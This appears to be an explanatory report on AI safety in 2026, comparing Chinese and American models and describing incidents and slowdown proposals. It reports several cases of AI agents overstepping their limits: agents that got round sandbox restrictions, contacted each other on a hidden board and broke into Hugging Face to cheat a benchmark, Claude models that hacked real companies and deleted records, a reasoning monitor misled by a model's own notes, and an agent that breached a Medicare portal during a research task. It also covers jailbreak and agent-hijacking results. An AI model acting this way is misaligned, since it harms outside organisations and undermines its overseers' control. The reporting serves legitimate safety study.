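| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | V4 in five fields | 8 months |

The leading Chinese models therefore seem to be about four to eight months behind the best American ones, with the longer lags in that range more likely for difficult, unfamiliar work. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the best Chinese models can handle tasks a quarter to half as long as the best American models.

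It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's estimate has grown slightly from the three-month average it found for 2023 to October 2025. UK AISI's estimate has shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. But by July no open-weight model had matched the large jump in hacking skill that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

### What the safety tests found

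These comparisons measure what the models can do and provide little evidence about how carefully DeepSeek works. The company has published less about that as its models have improved.

DeepSeek published a safety report on R1 as an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company tested R1 on six public safety benchmarks and on its own questions, in several languages and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It ran the tests with and without the risk-control system used on its own service. The distinction matters because someone who downloads R1 gets the model without that system. DeepSeek also acknowledged that open release creates a risk of misuse.

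DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4 describes the model's design, licence, uses and training data but reports no safety tests, and the technical report has no section on safety. DeepSeek may have done tests that it did not publish. Chinese rules require some testing before a company can offer a chatbot to the public, but this testing mainly covers what the chatbot says.

The most quoted outside test of DeepSeek's models comes from the US government. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested agents, which use a model to carry out tasks on a computer.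 Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

CAISI is not a neutral judge. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". Still, CAISI has published findings that favour DeepSeek. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The gap between 94% and 8% in the jailbreak test is also too large to dismiss as bias, though a different jailbreak might have produced a smaller gap.

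Academic studies found similar weaknesses. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and reported some evidence that it was much less safe than V3. The researchers also used R1 to write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on small open-weight models from Google and Meta. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), by contrast, found that DeepSeek's models handled direct harmful requests well, but that they were vulnerable to jailbreaks and their safety differed considerably between Chinese and English.

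*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), by a team at the Chinese state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, tested R1 and V3 in Chinese, using risk categories from a Chinese government standard. It aimed to fill a gap left by earlier tests, including those by Cisco and Enkrypt AI, which had reported serious flaws in R1. Cisco and Enkrypt AI sell AI security products, so they benefit when customers worry about such flaws. China Unicom has no obvious reason to exaggerate them, but it still thought the models' safety was worth studying.

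The safeguards on the newer Chinese models also did little to hinder the British and American institutes' tests. V4 occasionally refused a hacking task, but UK AISI overcame the refusals by asking a few more times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. To measure the full ability of the closed American models, the institutes had to test them with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

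### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

If the developer of a closed model discovers that criminals are using it, the developer can ban their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. DeepSeek can do the same on its own service, but it cannot control the copies of V4 that people have downloaded and can pass on. Releasing a safer version would not stop people from using the old one.

Open-weight models have benefits as well as these risks. UK AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own needs and rely on it not to change, and that some safety research requires access to the parameters. These models can also be very cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4. The lower price helps honest users, but it also lets an attacker make about 70 attempts with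 V4 for the price of one with Opus.

Companies outside China have also published open-weight models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and France's Mistral. Some Chinese companies keep models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.6 Plus. ChinaTalk describes a recent trend away from open release among Chinese laboratories, which V4 went against.

The companies differ in which models' weights they publish. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, in the same week as the closed GPT-5, which scored 150. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published the weights of their strongest models. Chinese releases therefore do more to shorten the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when anyone can have it without safeguards. On UK AISI's figures, companies have four to seven months to prepare their defences.

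In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark responded to those figures by contrasting a "controllable frontier" with a "lawless" one. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. His contrast is between open and closed models, and it would apply equally to an American company that published its best model.

### What Chinese rules require

China regulates what chatbots say much more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national content rules, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. These rules do not apply to research, internal use, or services offered only abroad.

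A 2024 government standard, which the China Unicom team used, sets out how to test a model before registration. It lists 31 risks, mostly concerning political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. Under the standard, companies should also watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it includes no test for these.

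The rules seem to work on the content they target. When CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English. This suggests that Chinese companies can change their models' behaviour when the government requires it, and that the government has not yet required much resistance to hacking requests.

Other Chinese documents address catastrophic risk directly, but none of them is binding.

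| Measure | Binding? | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Yes, for services to the Chinese public | Not specifically |
| Testing standard, 2024 | In practice, for registration | Mentions it, but requires no tests |
| National AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, revised 2025 | No | Yes: loss of control, and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
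| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | No | Yes: sets thresholds for stopping |
| Rules on human-like services, July 2026 | Yes | No: mainly emotional harm and the protection of children |

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, wrote its safety framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework resembles those of Western companies. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed further or used until the risk is reduced. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, none crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory builds its own models, so it has some incentive to find that development can continue.

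*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation that these evaluations increasingly resemble American and British ones. It also discusses how China could extend its existing rules to require tests for dangerous capabilities and stronger safeguards as the danger grows. This would be easier because a Chinese regulator already checks models before public release.

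DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 it joined 16 Chinese companies in making domestic safety commitments, which include having specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. These commitments don't require a company to stop if it finds a danger it cannot control.

### What researchers in different countries think

Surveys might be able to show whether Chinese researchers care much less about catastrophic risk than their colleagues abroad, but the existing ones cannot, because they include too few people from China or don't separate the answers by country.

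The largest survey, by University College London, covered more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. It included an open question about what worried them most about AI, and 3,718 answered it. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, 4% named the alignment or control of AI, and 11% named malicious use. Only 0.2%, or about seven people, named geopolitics. These figures suggest that few researchers worry most about an international race. They do not measure how dangerous researchers think AI is, because someone whose main worry is fraud may also fear extinction. Karanam gives no response rate and does not compare countries.

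*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that 272 invited experts were much more concerned about competition. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, and saw one another's reasons between rounds. They rated two risks as equally the most severe, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. But the study recorded only 17 panellists from Asia, about 6% of the total, so it is very limited evidence of Chinese opinion.

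An older survey does compare regions, though on a different question. In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 1,634 researchers to predict when machines would outperform people at every task, and 352 of them, about 21%, replied. Those who had studied in Asia expected this in about 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in about 74. Both groups may have changed their minds in the decade since. We also can't tell from the result which group would take more care, because people who expect powerful AI soon could see that as a reason to prepare or to hurry.

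Joint statements offer better evidence that some prominent Chinese researchers share the concern. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Five of its 14 steering committee members work at Chinese organisations, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Contributors came from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They agreed that the safety of open-weight models was a priority, and that developers should test these models for misuse before release, including by retraining them to do harm. They also wanted better ways to test models that hide their abilities from evaluators.

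These people chose to take part, so they are probably more concerned than their colleagues. They agreed on what to study rather than on what any company must do, and an employee's name on a research agenda does not bind the employer. No contributor is listed as working for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

### Whether the fear outruns the evidence

People who call Chinese developers reckless can point to real failings. DeepSeek released V4, its strongest model, in a form it can never withdraw, and published no safety tests. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 makes this look worse. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as a high biological risk as a precaution, and added matching safeguards when it released the model in August 2025. If V4 is about as capable in biology, DeepSeek gave everyone a model that OpenAI would not have released without those safeguards. V4 may be less dangerous than that, because CAISI measured general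 ability rather than skill with pathogens. Only DeepSeek could have checked before release, and it has not said whether it did.

It is harder to show that this carelessness is distinctively Chinese. The Future of Life Institute gave its four best grades to American companies and its three worst to an American, a Chinese and a French company. A company's nationality is therefore a poor guide to its conduct, especially outside the top four. American companies also usually reach each new level of capability several months before Chinese ones. If the main danger is that a developer loses control of the world's most advanced system, the first company to face it will probably be American.

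Critics who say that Chinese companies would never slow down have even less evidence. The tests of DeepSeek's models don't show what the company would do if its American rivals stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a firm races depends on how much it trusts a rival to stop too, and foreign developers have little evidence to base that trust on. Chinese developers have a similar problem, since they have watched four leading American companies weaken or drop their promises to pause.

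DeepSeek could reduce some of the doubt about its conduct by publishing safety results for its next model, as it did for R1, and by including tests of biological and hacking skills. This would reveal few commercial secrets. Until it does so, outsiders have reason to be suspicious of how it tests its models, but its silence does not prove that it would keep racing.

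## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

The companies that had to explain break-ins by their own AI agents in 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of the incidents happened while someone was testing what a model could do. The four companies had received the Future of Life Institute's best grades that summer, and all had published safety frameworks, whereas much of the suspicion about DeepSeek concerns what it has not published. The incidents are therefore a good test of the assumption that the danger comes from other, less careful developers.

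### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

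OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and to leave messages for one another. Between 10 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model did most of this.

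The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93% of the problems the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but then cited the goal of finding a solution.

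OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every problem, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. OpenAI says its scoring program did not make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

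OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant this was. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response.

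### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its test runs. By the next day, it had found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking ability. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet.

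Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

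In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. It withdrew that judgment in September, when it thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It added that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the company's records.

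Anthropic's researchers reran the Mythos 5 test from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop, one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism in July, may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most reruns.

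The September report also disclosed a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had left out some relevant records and missed the breach. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Irregular was also involved in incidents at Meta and Google. A Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that it had an incident during a test in May. The shared supplier matters because its mistakes can affect several careful developers at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's four breaches as a problem in the supply of tests rather than four separate failures of its models, which understates what Anthropic found about the models.

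### A research task in Australia

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to attack anything. A case involving one of OpenAI's agents gives some reason for doubt. In June, the agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

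The agent retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor. But the agent had been given a research task, not a hacking exercise. It was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so the case does not show that a customer's agent would do the same.

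In July, an Anthropic model sent false information about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test on randomly selected websites. The site's spam filter caught the message before any investigator saw it, and the police found no sign of a break-in.

### How long the companies took to notice

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the affected party | When the public knew |
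|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth breach (Anthropic) | January | August | By September | September |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | September |
| Philadelphia police website (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
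| Google test | May | By September | – | September |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

Most of the delay came before the developers discovered the breaches. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its first three breaches and about seven months to discover the one from January. Within days of each discovery, it told the organisations it could reach. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack fairly quickly, but agents had first gained unauthorised internet access in May, almost two months earlier.

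OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. It took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a review covering billions of runs, and at least another 29 to report it. It then sent the report to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, so the Australian government was also responsible for some of the delay.

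The affected organisations often did not notice the break-ins. Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, but neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed one. If the victim does not notice a breach and the developer is not checking for one, rivals and regulators are unlikely to learn of it. The models of racing firms assume a delay before a firm notices what its rival has done, but in these cases the developers took weeks or months to notice break-ins by their own systems.

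### What better intentions would have prevented

A developer has responsible intent if it wants to avoid harm and is willing to give something up to do so. It has effective control if it can keep its systems within the limits it sets and quickly notices when they exceed them. People who argue that a careful company should build AI before a careless one does usually assume that responsible intent guarantees effective control.

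The misconfigured tests show that developers can mean well and still fail to control their models. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular wanted the models to reach the internet, but someone needed to check the connection before the tests began. Anthropic believes that none of its four breaches would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. A missed check does not explain the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents got past barriers that the company had deliberately put in place.

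Better priorities would have helped most with monitoring. Anthropic found three breaches in about a day once it checked the test records it had kept, and it could have done this in April or May with little effort. OpenAI had working alarms, and its staff investigated them but underestimated the problem. More concern for safety might have made the people on call quicker to stop the test. They also needed to know what the other team had seen in May. That depends as much on how a company shares information internally as on its values.

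The models' behaviour is the hardest cause to remove. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the potential for misconduct this serious, and the company could not trace it to a single root cause in training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

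Monitoring cannot fully make up for this. Anthropic's new monitors block dangerous actions as they happen, and they reliably caught this behaviour in tests. But a separate system that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 breach. The model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion.

The evidence of commercial haste is only circumstantial. OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its internal services, which looks hurried, and a company that wants to release a model soon needs its test results soon. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not intended for release, and organisations with nothing to sell can have similar trouble. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI reported in August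 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

Rare failures add up when one developer runs many tests, just as a lapse becomes likely when there are many developers. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved a breach, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, another 100,000 similar runs would produce about four more breaches.

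Whatever their intentions, OpenAI and Anthropic did not meet Askell and colleagues' standard of responsibility in these tests, because they lacked good evidence that the risks were tolerable. A less careful company with weaker monitoring would probably have had the same problems and taken longer to discover them.

### Disclosure and its critics

The companies' main defence is that they told the public and changed their practices. OpenAI published a long technical report, isolated the research model and tightened its security. Anthropic points out that it searched its records without waiting for a complaint. It agreed to an investigation by METR, published the record of the Mythos 5 attack, and set stricter requirements for outside firms that test its models without safeguards. Both companies paused some of their work.

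Critics reply that the companies often made disclosures because of outside pressure. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and Google commented publicly after a press report. In a letter to Anthropic, the American congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted that the company did not begin its review until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He saw no indication that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. He also complained that the company had withheld its logs and had not said whether anyone had noticed unusual activity earlier.

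Casar's point about timing is fair, but Anthropic found breaches that the victims had not noticed, and it could probably have kept them secret. Its September report supports his demand for more evidence, because it showed that the July account had been too favorable to the models. Without the September report, outsiders would have had only the July account.

Outside investigations have limits too. The three researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact their report. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including of whether particular training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. One of the three, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning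 shot and possibly the last one.

All of this evidence is biased against companies that look for problems and publish them. Suppose that two developers each have ten similar incidents in a year. One searches its records thoroughly and publishes eight, while the other barely looks and publishes one. The first will appear eight times as dangerous, although it is easier to trust. The 2026 incidents therefore cannot show that OpenAI and Anthropic have worse control than Chinese developers or smaller American ones. If another developer has published no incidents, that is not evidence that its agents have stayed out of outside systems.

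### What governments have done

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in late September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). In October, it issued subpoenas for documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency asked for marketing materials and reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding of wrongdoing.

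At an Australian parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the Medicare breach. The company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon said that staff could now stop a training run if a model misused the internet. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was absent.

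Six days later, the committee sent the prime minister its early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

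A separate government review made 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all in November. They include compulsory reporting of breaches and of misconduct by AI systems, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new regulator would be able to test models and impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary at the time.

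OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct. It also expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly, so that admitting a breach would put them at less of a disadvantage.

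The government has not yet said how quickly companies will have to report breaches. If the deadline runs from the day a company discovers one, it would have shortened only the last month or so of OpenAI's 83-day delay. To shorten the rest, the law would also have to require companies to check what their agents have been doing.

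## The 2026 proposals to slow down together, and how compliance could be checked

A company that promptly reports break-ins by its AI agents still has to keep up with rivals. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began saying their companies might need to slow down and that none could do it alone.

### The letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,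 and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives.

The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder notes that the signers disagreed with one another, and the narrow request probably made it easier for them all to sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* cites a count suggesting that about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. xAI was the only leading American company missing.

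Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, thought the letter's wording was far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but thought fewer people would have signed a stronger one.

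In early September, a document from the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to act before governments did by negotiating a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

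He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The second step would need an exemption from US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. For the third, Amodei suggested a speed limit on AI that improves AI,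 which he thought was barely possible, and compared it to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay, in which he rejected a full pause but proposed five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them. Companies at or near the frontier would have to accept audits, host independent evaluators, and assess risks both when they start to train a model and when they release it. Authorities could block a model that fell short of the safety standards for its level of capability. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

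Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days. Suppose a company takes four months to build each generation of models and relies entirely on the newest model to build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models.

### How rivals and governments answered

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the essay. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed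 support.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in November, when he warned against a "handover" of society to AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

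Altman's promise, which concerned inspection, was the most concrete of these replies. Nobody promised to train models more slowly if the others did.

President Trump rejected the idea. Rendall and colleagues quote him replying in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China. But on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says it also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord may make the companies easier to inspect, but it has no legal force and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

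### The talks with China

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI alongside trade in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November.

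The dialogue between the US and China has produced few results so far. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as newly established. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he says he expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session by the end of November.

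Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how it would work. A rule about military decisions also would not slow the development of more capable models.

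Trump's public position is unclear. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But VOA reports that in Shenzhen he had vowed to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI.

Chinese statements are also mixed. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the official news agency, Xinhua, as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. But the state-run *Global Times* attacked Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and protect an American monopoly. That criticism has some basis, since Amodei wants to slow down while continuing to deny China advanced chips. No leading Chinese developer appears to have offered to slow down.

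During the talks, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier.

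### What the companies stopped by themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work without waiting for an agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the July attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives further dates.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
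| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From September; no announced end |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January at the earliest |
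| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

OpenAI announced its September pause after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly that the pause is over, but it has probably ended at least in part. By October, OpenAI's researchers were using more agent work than in September, and Epoch AI has since tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI may have done some of that model's training before the pause.

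Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, so Anthropic's delay could matter more than a pause in testing. Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

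Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, in the same month it had planned to start pretraining its next model.

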